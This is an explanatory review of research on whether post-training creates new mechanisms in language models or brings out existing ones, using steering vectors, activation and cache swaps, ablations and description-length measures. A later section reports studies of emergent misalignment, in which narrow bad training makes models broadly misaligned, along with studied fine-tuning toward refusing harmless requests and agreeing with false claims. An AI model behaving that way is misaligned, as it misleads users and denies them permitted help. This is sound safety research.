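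gap recovered = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (thinking accuracy − base accuracy)

For example, Qwen2.5-32B solved 69.5% of the school maths problems in GSM8K, and a reinforcement-learned model solved 97.2%. A hybrid of the two solved 95.5%, recovering about 94% of the gap between them. The table averages the results on GSM8K and two harder problem sets.

| Base model | Thinking model | How the thinking model learned | Gap recovered |
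|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | ORZ-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ORZ-7B | Reinforcement learning | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B | Distillation | −2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | −3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-14B | Distillation | 19% |
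| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 20% |

The hybrids recovered 76% of the gap on average for the models trained with reinforcement learning and 11% for the other five. Without QwQ, which had both kinds of training, the average for the distilled models is about 8.5%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation also changes the mechanisms or adds new ones.

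### What the thinking model contributes

In the hybrid, the thinking model decides when to steer and which vector to use, so the hybrid's success doesn't show that the base model could solve the problems alone. Venhoff and colleagues tested two of the reinforcement-learned models and found that both these choices and the trained vectors matter. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap. Choosing the category at random reduced that to between 20% and 28%. When steering was applied at random positions, recovery fell to 28% for the larger model, and the smaller hybrid did worse than its base model. With random directions in place of the trained vectors, both hybrids did worse than their base models.

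The small share of steered tokens can't rule out that the steering passes on answers from the thinking model. Venhoff and colleagues argue that steering only 5 to 12% of tokens, as they did with the reinforcement-learned models, supplies too little information to produce the right answers by itself. That argument is weak because steering 12% of the tokens in a 500-token solution means 60 choices among perhaps 15 categories, which could carry more than 200 bits, and specifying a whole number below 1,000 takes only about 10. The steering probably isn't passing on answers this way, though, since the vectors correspond to general kinds of sentence.

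The gap also depends on how well the base model does without steering. Venhoff and colleagues gave it a minimal question-and-answer prompt so that the prompt would not supply the reasoning. Qwen2.5-32B scored about 69% on GSM8K in the 2026 version of the paper but 92.6% in the October 2025 version. A different prompt or way of scoring might therefore also have revealed some of the ability that the hybrid recovers.

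### Does distillation install new mechanisms?

The October 2025 version reported recovering up to 91% of the gap and concluded, more broadly, that training with reinforcement learning mainly teaches when to use existing skills. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, repeats the claim that base models have these abilities and that reinforcement learning teaches when to activate them. But four of the five pairs in the October 2025 version involved distilled models, the kind for which the 2026 version recovers little.

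The results for two of these pairs changed a great deal between the 2025 and 2026 versions. The hybrid of Llama 3.1 8B and its distilled version recovered 56% of the gap on GSM8K in 2025 and −3% in 2026. For Qwen2.5-32B and its distilled version, the figure fell from 82% to 32%, though the 82% was not very informative because the gap was only 2.2 percentage points. The models were the same both times, so the differences must come from changes in the method and the evaluation. A low score under one method is therefore weak evidence that the base model lacks something.

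Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low recovery for distilled models could come from limitations in how they optimised the vectors. In the hybrid for the 14-billion-parameter distilled model, almost all the steering used just two kinds of step, restating the problem and commenting on the model's own thinking, so it hardly tested whether the base model could carry out the others.

Qwen2.5-32B is the most useful comparison because it is the base model for three of the thinking models. It solved 95.5% of the GSM8K problems with vectors trained on the reinforcement-learned model's solutions, and 78.4% with vectors trained on the distilled model's solutions. The base model can evidently carry out the steps needed for most of these problems when guided, so the lower score doesn't show that it lacks them. It may lack the distilled model's particular way of reasoning, or a handful of vectors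 may reproduce that reasoning poorly.

Recovery also rises with size among the distilled models, from roughly zero for the two smallest to about 20% for the two largest. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that larger base models already have more of the mechanisms that distillation teaches. If so, whether distillation installs a mechanism depends on the base model, and the general conclusion is too strong. However, the type of base model, rather than size, could explain the difference, because the two smallest are a Llama model and a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, while the two largest are general Qwen models.

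The contrast between distillation and reinforcement learning may still be real. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports a similar contrast in image-generation models, comparing steering vectors with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model's weights. LoRA recovered detectably more than steering vectors of the same size after supervised fine-tuning, but not after reinforcement learning. Imitation can also teach a model to write things it would almost never have written, whereas reinforcement learning has to start from the model's own attempts. So distillation plausibly changes more, but the low recovery doesn't establish that what distillation adds was absent from the base model.

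### Vectors that reinforcement learning trains directly

Adding the same vectors at every token tests the base model without a thinking model deciding when to steer. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) froze a model's weights and used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer. This raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on GSM8K from 0.6% to 73.8%, compared with 78.9% after training all the weights. On MATH, a harder problem set not used in training, the same vectors raised accuracy from 1.5% to 48.7%, compared with 40.8% after training all the weights.

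The near-zero starting scores exaggerate the improvement, much of which was probably a change in answer format. The reward required answers in a particular kind of box, which the base model presumably rarely used. When Venhoff and colleagues used another prompt and had a language model grade the answers, the same base model solved 51.9% of the GSM8K problems.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, examined what such vectors do. On six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 14.3% when it sampled its answers at random, 42.9% with a trained vector in every layer, and 43.8% after full training. Greedy decoding without any training raised the average to 24.8%, closing more than a third of the gap between random sampling and full training.

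A vector added in the last layer cannot change any earlier computation, so it can only make some tokens more likely than others. In this model, it mostly made the answer more likely to start with "To". When Sinii and colleagues instead added that word to the end of each prompt, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three quarters of the last-layer vector's gain. Adding one word can't give a model mathematical ability, so this is strong evidence that the base model already had much of it. It is not evidence of a reasoning direction inside the model, though someone who saw only the accuracy might have thought it was.

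Trained vectors can add information that the base model lacks, although arguments based on them usually assume that they only amplify what it already contains. The 2025 study calls this a working assumption. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) tested it in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* by training one vector per layer on arbitrary rules that pretraining could not have taught, such as a made-up table that assigns an answer to each word. The vectors learned these rules as well as LoRA did. The base model could already use a table, and the vectors supplied its contents. Gröger and colleagues therefore count an ability as already present only if the vector also works on inputs outside its training data. The vectors that transferred from GSM8K to MATH pass this test.

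Trained vectors also partly transfer between related models. In the table below, 100% is the gain the receiving model gets from its own vectors.

| Model | Base model's vectors in the instruction-tuned model | Instruction-tuned model's vectors in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 94% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 28% |

Sinii and colleagues take the transfer as a sign that fine-tuning largely preserves the relevant directions. But in the last column, adding the fine-tuned model's vector to the base model produced only about a third of the improvement that the base model's own vectors could produce. This is the obvious test for whether the base model lacks a mechanism, and it can understate what the base model can do.

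### Why a vector can fail although the mechanism is present

The difference of means may give a poor vector even when a good one exists. Gröger and colleagues compared trained vectors with three kinds of vector computed from activations, including the difference of means, on nine behaviours and 18 models, most of them instruction-tuned. The models showed the target behaviour 68% of the time with trained vectors and 17% with the best of the computed ones. For simple operations that the models could already do, such as copying the input or repeating its last word, the figures were 87% and 10%. A researcher who used only the computed vectors would have wrongly concluded that the models lacked many of these abilities.

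A vector can also fail because it is in the wrong layer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained in layers 23 and 24 gave an average accuracy of about 21%, while those in layers 22 and 25 gave 36% and 38%. They traced the problem to a step in layer 25 that rescales the activations, which has nothing to do with whether the model can reason. Moving a good vector to another layer may not work, because its effect changes direction as it passes through the network. After several layers, the change it caused was almost at right angles to the vector trained for the layer it had reached.

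The vector's strength also has to be right. If it is too weak, nothing happens, and if it is too strong, the model may write nonsense. In the experiments by Gröger and colleagues, a trained vector typically kept at least half its effect between 0.61 and 1.86 times its original strength. The upper limit is about three times the lower one, so someone who tried strengths of 1, 10 and 100 would miss this range about half the time. Doubling the strength at each step would be enough to find it.

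Some behaviours may need several directions at once. If the arithmetic checker writes a correction only when one signal marks an error and another marks a suitable place to interrupt, adding either signal alone produces no correction. Ward and colleagues suspect that backtracking depends on a combination of signals, partly because their vector worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones. In such cases, testing vectors one at a time could miss a connection that the base model has.

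Finally, fine-tuning may have rotated the direction. The two backtracking vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.74, which means they are about 42 degrees apart. Gröger and colleagues found that trained vectors typically kept at least half their effect when rotated by up to 50 degrees. That limit fell to 26 degrees when the researchers rotated the vector for one trait, such as answering in a certain language, towards the vector for another. A 42-degree rotation could therefore be harmless or disable the vector, depending on what lies in the new direction.

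A researcher can try to correct for this by fitting a linear map between the two models' activations on ordinary text and using it to translate the vector. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) describes using such a map to move steering vectors from a small model to a larger one. Fitting the map on text unrelated to the behaviour makes the map itself less likely to supply the missing signal.

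Training the vector in the base model makes a failure more informative because the vector doesn't have to be translated from another model. Gröger and colleagues trained vectors to make OLMo 2 7B write in 42 non-Latin scripts at successive stages of its pretraining. After 9 billion tokens, the model produced only seven or eight of the scripts with trained vectors, but at least 40 with LoRA. After 105 billion tokens, the two methods did about equally well. LoRA's early success shows that the training examples were good enough. The vectors' early failure is therefore reasonable evidence that the model could not yet write most of the scripts when a constant vector was added to its activations, though it could learn to do so with a small change to its weights.

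## What do swapped activations and ablations show?

Swapping activations between a base model and its fine-tuned version shows where the two differ in a way that affects a behaviour, and ablation shows what the behaviour depends on. Neither method directly shows whether fine-tuning created the parts involved. But a swap carries over everything a component computed on a particular text, so researchers don't have to guess the right direction or strength, as they would with a steering vector.

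To swap activations, the researcher runs the base and fine-tuned models on the same text, copies the activations of chosen components from one model into the other, and lets the receiving model continue with its own weights. This makes sense because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so most attention heads and directions still correspond between the two models. If the models had been trained separately, the same head could have unrelated functions in each.

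### Sufficiency and necessity

A researcher can copy the fine-tuned model's middle-layer activations into the base model just after the error "17 + 26 = 53". If the base model then writes a correction, those activations are sufficient to produce the behaviour in it. The researcher can also copy the base model's activations into the fine-tuned model. If the corrections stop, the fine-tuned model's activations were necessary. If they continue, the base model's activations may already contain the error signal, unless the signal reached the later layers by a path the swap didn't change.

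A component can be sufficient for a correction without being necessary. If two attention heads each carry the error signal, either can trigger the correction, so it still happens when one head is removed. When a correction needs two signals at once, a component that carries only one of them can be necessary but not sufficient.

A successful swap doesn't show which weights fine-tuning changed. *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes the source of information from the place where it takes effect, which is what activation patching finds. If fine-tuning changed only layer 5 and the result first affects the output at layer 20, a swap at layer 20 will still work.

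A swap can also fail because activations from another model disrupt the receiving model. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a control for this in a comparison of two post-training checkpoints. The comparison uses pairs of arithmetic problems that differ in whether a digit is carried, such as 47 + 32 and 47 + 38. One swap inserts the other checkpoint's activations from the problem with the opposite carry, and a second inserts its activations from the same problem. Both swaps use the other checkpoint's activations, so subtracting the second effect from the first leaves the effect of the carry. The experiment was exploratory and covered only 15 pairs, but any swap between a base model and its fine-tuned version could use the same control.

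### Tracking objects in boxes

The best-known comparison of a circuit before and after fine-tuning supports the view that fine-tuned models reuse the base model's circuit. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, gave models descriptions of seven boxes ("The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q...") and had them complete "Box F contains the". They tested LLaMA 7B, a true base model, and three fine-tuned versions of it. Fine-tuning on arithmetic raised accuracy from 66% to 82%, although the training had nothing to do with boxes.

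To find the circuit in LLaMA, researchers replaced activations along one path at a time with activations from a scrambled version of the task, and kept the heads whose paths mattered most. This left 72 attention heads in four groups. The first group seems to gather information about each part of the description. The second finds the position of the right object, the third passes that position to the last token, and the fourth uses it to fetch the object.

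They then replaced the output of every other head with its average and measured how well each model did with the same 72 heads.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, 72 heads | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | Nothing (base model) | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna 7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat 7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat 7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 82% | 72% | 88% |

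Random circuits of the same size scored 1% or less, so the base model's circuit accounts for much of the fine-tuned models' performance. But when Prakash and colleagues searched the two arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72. The additional heads did the same jobs as the old ones. Fine-tuning could therefore be said to have added about 100 heads if the mechanism is defined by its components, or nothing if it is defined by its algorithm. The method ranks heads without a clear cut-off, so some of the 100 may already have been doing the same job weakly in LLaMA.

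Copying the output of the fourth group of heads from either arithmetic model into LLaMA raised its accuracy to the arithmetic model's level. However, these heads' output already identifies the object, so the swap partly copies the answer. Copying the output of the heads that transmit the position also raised accuracy substantially. This is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism, because LLaMA's own heads had to use the improved position to find the object.

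The main limitation is the choice of behaviour. LLaMA was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing among seven objects, so it must already have had some mechanism for the task. The study shows that fine-tuning can improve an existing mechanism, but it provides little evidence about behaviours that a base model doesn't show at all.

Later work has also complicated the account of the mechanism. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examines how tracking by position fails as the number of items grows, and proposes two other mechanisms. The lexical mechanism retrieves the answer from the group that contains the item in the question, while the reflexive mechanism uses a pointer from the answer to itself. According to the paper, the lexical mechanism is impossible when the answer comes before the item mentioned in the question, as it does in all of Prakash and colleagues' descriptions. Their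 models might have differed on descriptions that put the box first.

### A signal that base models have but don't use

Swaps have also shown that fine-tuning can change how a model uses information the base model already represents. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether statements, some of them negated, were true. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations, separated true from false statements almost perfectly in every model. Several base models still answered poorly about negated statements, and post-training corrected this.

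Laubrock then swapped activations between the two versions of four models. By the middle layers, the improvement was in the activations at the tokens after the statement, including the question. In lower layers, the statement's own activations also contributed, strongly in one model.

This result, in true base models, fairly closely matches the case where a model has the parts but not the connection. A probe could read whether the statement was true, but this information didn't properly influence the answer until post-training changed how the model processed the later tokens. The match isn't perfect, since a probe can read information that no part of the model uses, and the contribution from the lower layers suggests that the representation changed somewhat too. Some base models might also have answered better with a different prompt.

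### Swapping what a model has stored about the prompt

A transformer writing a token draws on earlier tokens through keys and values, which are lists of numbers stored for each earlier token at every attention layer. Keys determine how much attention a token receives, and values determine what information it passes on. Together they form the KV cache, which in a standard transformer is the only route by which earlier tokens affect later ones. Swapping the cache therefore separates fine-tuning's effect on how the model reads the prompt from its effect on how the model writes the answer.

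In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) swapped caches in both directions for Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They call these models "base", but all three were already instruction-tuned before the fine-tuning that the experiment studied. The results therefore can't show what pretraining produced, and "starting model" is a safer name.

They fine-tuned each starting model separately on 12 tasks, using LoRA:

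- Four conventions: answering in German, writing only in lowercase, refusing harmless requests, and showing working when told to give only the answer.
- Four dispositions: agreeing with false claims, and broad misalignment after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice.
- Four capabilities: turning shipping records into a structured format, parsing requests into trees of labels (semantic parsing), and transcribing Georgian and Hungarian words into phonetic symbols.

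The swap covered the prompt without its last token, the whole prompt, or the prompt and the whole answer. The conventions mostly transferred to the starting model, and the dispositions transferred substantially once the swap included the last prompt token or the answer. With the largest swap on Qwen2.5, for example, 4.8% of answers were misaligned, compared with 7.2% for the model fine-tuned on medical advice and none for the starting model. The capabilities mostly did not transfer, apart from some success with phonetic transcription.

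In the other direction, giving a fine-tuned model the starting model's cache removed most of the conventions and dispositions but usually had much less effect on the capabilities. Loos and Eberle combine the two directions in a four-way classification, shown here with one example for each cell:

| | The fine-tuned model relies on its own cache | The fine-tuned model doesn't rely on its own cache |
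|---|---|---|
| Its cache is sufficient in the starting model | The behaviour is in the cache: answering in German | The cache and the fine-tuned weights are each enough: showing working, on Llama |
| Its cache is not sufficient | The behaviour needs both the cache and the fine-tuned weights: misalignment on Qwen, when the swap leaves out the last prompt token | The behaviour is in the fine-tuned weights: semantic parsing |

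The classification depends on which tokens are swapped and on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights. Including one more token in the swap can move misalignment from the bottom left cell to the top left. When trained at the usual rate of 0.00001, Qwen2.5 stopped answering in German after receiving the starting model's cache. When trained at 20 times that rate, it still answered in German 86% of the time, which puts the same behaviour in the top right cell.

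### What a failed cache swap leaves open

A failed transfer shows that this fine-tuned model's cache doesn't carry the behaviour, but the starting model may still have the parts needed to produce it. When Loos and Eberle trained all of Qwen2.5's weights at a high learning rate, the fine-tuned model answered in German at least 97% of the time, but its cache made the starting model do so only 21% of the time. The starting model could write German, since explicit instructions produced all the conventions about as well as fine-tuning did. The fine-tuned model apparently produced the behaviour mostly while writing the answer, so its cache no longer carried much of it.

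Semantic parsing is less clear-cut. The task uses 117 labels for kinds of request and 77 for their details, and the prompt never lists them. A starting model could not have known these labels without having seen them before, so fine-tuning probably did teach something new. We can infer this from the design of the task, but not from the failed swap. The starting model very probably had other parts of the skill, such as recognising that someone wants to set an alarm.

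Caches can carry capabilities as well as conventions and dispositions. Loos and Eberle cite work in which researchers trained caches specifically to improve reasoning and matched the accuracy of fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning, however, creates no particular pressure to put a capability in the cache, because the fine-tuned weights are also available while the model writes.

A successful transfer shows that the starting model can use what the cache supplies, but the starting model may be unable to compute it. Steering with a vector taken from a fine-tuned model has the same limit. Success is even less informative when the swap includes the answer tokens, because the fine-tuned model then also processes every word the starting model writes.

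### Removing a direction may not remove the information

Researchers often test whether a model needs some information by removing a direction from its activations and checking whether the behaviour fails. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows that this can leave the information in place. Suppose a model stores a value *y* twice, as the pair (*y*, *y*), and a probe reads the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, *y*), from which a new probe can still read *y*. If later layers use the first copy, the behaviour fails even though the information is still there. If they use the second, the behaviour continues, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model did not need the information.

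In small models trained on tasks such as counting open brackets, a new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case Jiang checked. In one of these models, removing the direction had reduced accuracy on the task itself by nearly a third.

A stronger method removes a direction, trains a new probe, removes that probe's direction, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than chance. In two small pretrained models that Jiang had fine-tuned, this reduced relative accuracy on the task by 71% and 89%, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by less than 3%. The method can't rule out information that only a nonlinear probe could read. It also doesn't show when the model acquired the information, so finding that a fine-tuned model needs it is not evidence that the mechanism was reused from the base model or that it is new.

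### Suppressing a signal during fine-tuning

To find out whether fine-tuning depends on something already in the base model, a researcher can suppress it during training. For the arithmetic checker, the researcher finds the error direction in the base model before fine-tuning and removes it from the activations at every training step. If *u* is a vector of length 1 along that direction, each activation *h* becomes *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*. The researcher then sees whether the checker still develops.

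| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The behaviour doesn't develop, but the model learns the training task | Fine-tuning normally builds the behaviour on the suppressed signal |
| The model learns neither the behaviour nor the training task | Very little, because the ablation may have blocked learning in general |
| The behaviour develops, but a new probe can still read the signal | Very little, because the ablation didn't remove the signal |
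| The behaviour develops, and no probe can read the signal | Fine-tuning can do without the signal, by using another existing one or building a new one |

Researchers have mostly applied this test to emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, describe the method as choosing directions with interpretability tools, removing them throughout training, and then testing the model with nothing removed. With directions from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, the method reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold in a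 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) took four directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. To find them, Nadaf had the model read the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once with the same speaker described as careful. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning lowered the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing four random directions left it at 27.5%.

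But the model also stopped learning to give the bad advice it was trained on. Its score for that behaviour fell from 0.902 to zero, which puts the result in the second row of the table. Nadaf points out that this score shares a scale with the measure of misalignment, so one couldn't easily change without the other. Even so, we can't tell from the experiment whether the ablation blocked the spread from bad advice to general misalignment or stopped the model from learning to give bad advice.

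How the directions are suppressed also matters. When Nadaf prevented the weight updates from moving along the same four directions, misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. This experiment and the earlier one trained different sets of weights, so they aren't perfectly comparable. But someone who had run only this one could have concluded that the directions were irrelevant.

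Drake and Eberstadt tried to prevent misalignment by steering a 7-billion-parameter model's activations away from a misalignment direction while training it on bad medical advice, but misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7%. With random directions, it was between 15.5% and 19.4%. Steering pushes the activations past zero along the direction, while projection only removes their component along it. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensated for the push by using the direction more. The result is therefore evidence that the direction matters.

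### When training takes another route

A gentler method keeps the training task intact. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, chose 20 latents in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that could both cause misalignment in the starting model and reduce it in a misaligned version. During fine-tuning, they added a penalty whenever one of these latents moved beyond its strength in the starting model in the harmful direction:

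total loss = loss on the training task + λ × average squared movement in the harmful direction

A larger λ makes the penalty stronger. Averaged over six kinds of bad training data, a fairly strong penalty reduced misalignment by 93%, while performance on the training task fell by about 4%. This result belongs in the first row of the table and is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning produces broad misalignment by strengthening these latents. The starting model was instruction-tuned, so the result doesn't show that pretraining created them.

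However, these results came from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. It also returned when they froze all the layers after layer 20, the layer where the penalty applied. When they copied the starting model's layer-20 activations into the new model at each token of the answer, the misalignment disappeared, so a harmful signal was evidently still reaching that layer. In a second search, they found other latents at layer 20 that could affect misalignment, and penalising both sets kept it lower.

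The route can also change without any suppression. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA at different ranks (the rank limits how many independent directions each weight change can use). Misalignment fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64, and was about 0.3% when they trained all the weights. Training at rank 1 moved the activations towards the misalignment direction, while full training moved them slightly away from it. They suggest that a small update reuses an existing persona, while a full update has enough capacity to build a dedicated circuit for insecure code. If so, training on the same data could reuse a mechanism or create a new one depending on the training method, though their evidence for the dedicated circuit is indirect.

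In a true base model, a classifier using the misalignment direction ranked a misaligned answer above an aligned one about 89% of the time, but adding the direction mostly made the model incoherent. The representation therefore seems to predate post-training, although the pretraining text may have included answers from other companies' chatbots.

Suppose that researchers removed every readable trace of the error signal from a base model throughout fine-tuning, and the arithmetic checker developed anyway. This would show that fine-tuning can produce a checker without the existing signal, but not that it did so in the ordinary run, when the signal was available and probably easier to use. The researchers would also have to remove the base model's error signal from the ordinary fine-tuned model. If its corrections stopped, the ordinary run had probably built on the existing signal. If they continued,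 the model might have a new mechanism, or a second route that was also in the base model. Nadaf's results show how much the timing of removal can matter. Removing the four directions throughout training prevented the misalignment entirely, while removing them after fine-tuning eliminated only 36% of it.

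## How much training does the base model need to acquire the behaviour?

If prompts, steering vectors and swapped activations all fail to make the base model correct wrong sums, a researcher can still train it to do so. With enough examples it will almost certainly learn, so success alone doesn't show what mechanisms the model had before training. The number of examples it needs may be better evidence. It should need only a few if it already detects errors and can write corrections, but many more if it also has to learn to detect errors.

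The number of examples is a crude measure of training because an example can be anything from a single word to a solution thousands of tokens long. Some researchers count bits of information instead.

### Counting the bits a model takes from its examples

A model's loss on an example, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct answer. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, and a quarter gives 2 bits. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use this loss to measure how much a model absorbs during fine-tuning:

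excess description length = sum over examples of (loss on the example before the model trains on it − final test loss)

The final test loss is the average loss on new examples after training. Subtracting it removes whatever the model never learns to predict. The remainder is the information the model learned from its examples and can apply to new ones.

Suppose a base model trains on four examples, with losses of 2.0, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.4 bits just before it trains on each, and ends with a test loss of 0.3. Its excess description length is the sum of each loss minus the final test loss, which is 1.7 + 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 3 bits. A second model trains on 100 examples with an average loss of 1.3 bits and also ends at 0.3, so its excess description length is 100 × 1.0 = 100 bits. Both models end up equally good at the task, but the second took in over 30 times as much information to get there. This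 suggests that the first already had most of the ability.

The total also depends on how the models were trained. If the first model had trained with a lower learning rate, its four losses might have been 2.0, 1.8, 1.5 and 1.2. Repeated passes through the same examples could still bring the final loss down to 0.3. The total would then be 5.3 bits, even though the starting model is the same. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the training method fixed when comparing totals.

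### How a total can mislead

Donoway and colleagues use simple mathematical models of learning to show what affects the measure. In one model, a task requires both an ability and an output format. Suppose every correction in the training examples is written as "Correction: 43", a layout new to the base model. The model might already detect the error perfectly and still lose 8 bits on the layout in each of the first ten examples. Those 80 bits would make it look as if the model had to be taught the checker. Donoway and colleagues suggest scoring only the answer tokens, or teaching the format separately beforehand.

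The opposite mistake can happen when the behaviour applies to few inputs. Learning a rule that lowers the loss by Δ bits on a share π of the inputs lowers the average loss by only π × Δ. For example, if wrong sums make up 1% of the test texts and learning to correct them lowers the loss by 5 bits each time, the average falls by 0.05 bits per text. The total would be small even if fine-tuning had built the checker from scratch. A researcher can avoid this by training and testing only on sums, with plenty of wrong ones.

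The measure also excludes anything the model learns that doesn't carry over to new examples. If the training labels are random, the model may memorise all of them, none of which it knew before, but its predictions on new examples don't improve, so the expected total is zero.

Donoway and colleagues also look at how the total grows with the amount of data. They consider a task made up of many separate facts, each of which the model learns from one example. With 100 facts, the information absorbed per example, as a share of the saving from a known fact, is about 5% after 10 examples, peaks at 30% after about 180, and falls to 19% by 500. They propose this rise as a sign of teaching, because if the model already knows the facts, the gain per example should fall from the start. The sign works only for abilities with many parts, because a model would learn a new single-part behaviour from the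 first example or two and show almost no rise.

### What real models absorb

*Bits That Count*, a paper presented at ICML 2026, applies excess description length to real models on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. It reports that a few bits from a single example can often unlock a large part of a model's best performance, and that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform comparably.

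That comparison needs an independent way to tell which abilities a model already had, and Donoway and colleagues describe an experiment that provides one. They first taught a model multiplication written with operators, then measured how much information it needed to learn a related task. The earlier training reduced that amount by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Because the researchers put the knowledge there themselves, this is good evidence that prior knowledge reduces the information needed. But a skill that a model has just learned in fine-tuning may be much easier to elicit than one learned from examples scattered through its pretraining, so the size of the reduction may not apply to base models in general.

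Another way to limit the information is to limit how many parameters training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 paper also led by Donoway, trained small random selections of a model's parameters. Training between 10 and 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. Even tens of thousands is a tiny fraction of the parameters in a model with billions, so most of what the fully trained model can do on these tasks must come from pretraining. But performance rose along a smooth S-shaped curve as the number of trained parameters grew, so the curve has no clear point that separates elicitation from teaching.

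Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further, using reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with an update of only 13 numbers (26 bytes). A fixed formula spread these numbers across the model's existing weights. Accuracy on the GSM8K word problems rose from 76% to 91%, compared with about 95% after much larger updates.

The 13 trained parameters take up only 26 bytes, which can't hold much arithmetic. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, perhaps by writing longer solutions. Much of the 15-point gain on GSM8K could even come from the evaluation, since the same model scored 88.2% before training in another of their experiments, which used different settings. The results on harder problems are more convincing. On problems from AMC, an American school competition,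 training 13 parameters raised accuracy from 30.0% to 54.5%, while full training reached 62.5%.

Most of these models were instruction-tuned, and base models may need larger updates. Training only 196 parameters gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 87% of the improvement it got from full training, averaged over six sets of problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which seems to be the only base model in that comparison, got 29% with 196 parameters and 70% with 392, which is still a tiny fraction of the model's parameters.

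The amount of training a behaviour needs depends partly on the training method. When Morris and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, accuracy reached 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, compared with 95% for reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to perform as well. Both methods started from the same model, so the difference can't come from what the model already contained. The researchers' explanation is that imitation makes a model learn every detail of the example solutions, relevant or not, whereas a reward only indicates which of its own attempts succeeded. If that is right, an ability can seem to require a large update because the examples contain a lot of irrelevant detail.

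### Can 29 solutions teach a model to reason?

The amount of training needed bears on the claim that distillation installs new mechanisms. Venhoff and colleagues based that claim on how little of a distilled model's performance they could recover by steering its base model. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* instead tests distillation itself, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Instruct models on 29 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek used to make its distilled models. The 32-billion-parameter version recovered substantial reasoning performance, while the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions improved slightly or got worse.

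At 32 billion parameters, distillation probably brings out much that is already in the base model. 29 solutions seem too few to teach a general method of solving mathematical problems to a model that had none of the parts. This weakens Venhoff and colleagues' interpretation for large models and fits their observation that steering recovered more of the gap in the larger distilled pairs.

Still, if each of the 29 solutions were 5,000 tokens long and the model absorbed a tenth of a bit per token, it would absorb 14,500 bits, far more than the few bits that *Bits That Count* describes. The starting model also matters. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, DeepSeek's own distilled models started from base models, while nearly all the others started from instruction-tuned ones. Instruction tuning may have taught Qwen to work through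 problems in steps before it saw any of the 29 solutions. And even if training on those solutions recovers substantial performance, full distillation may still add something new.

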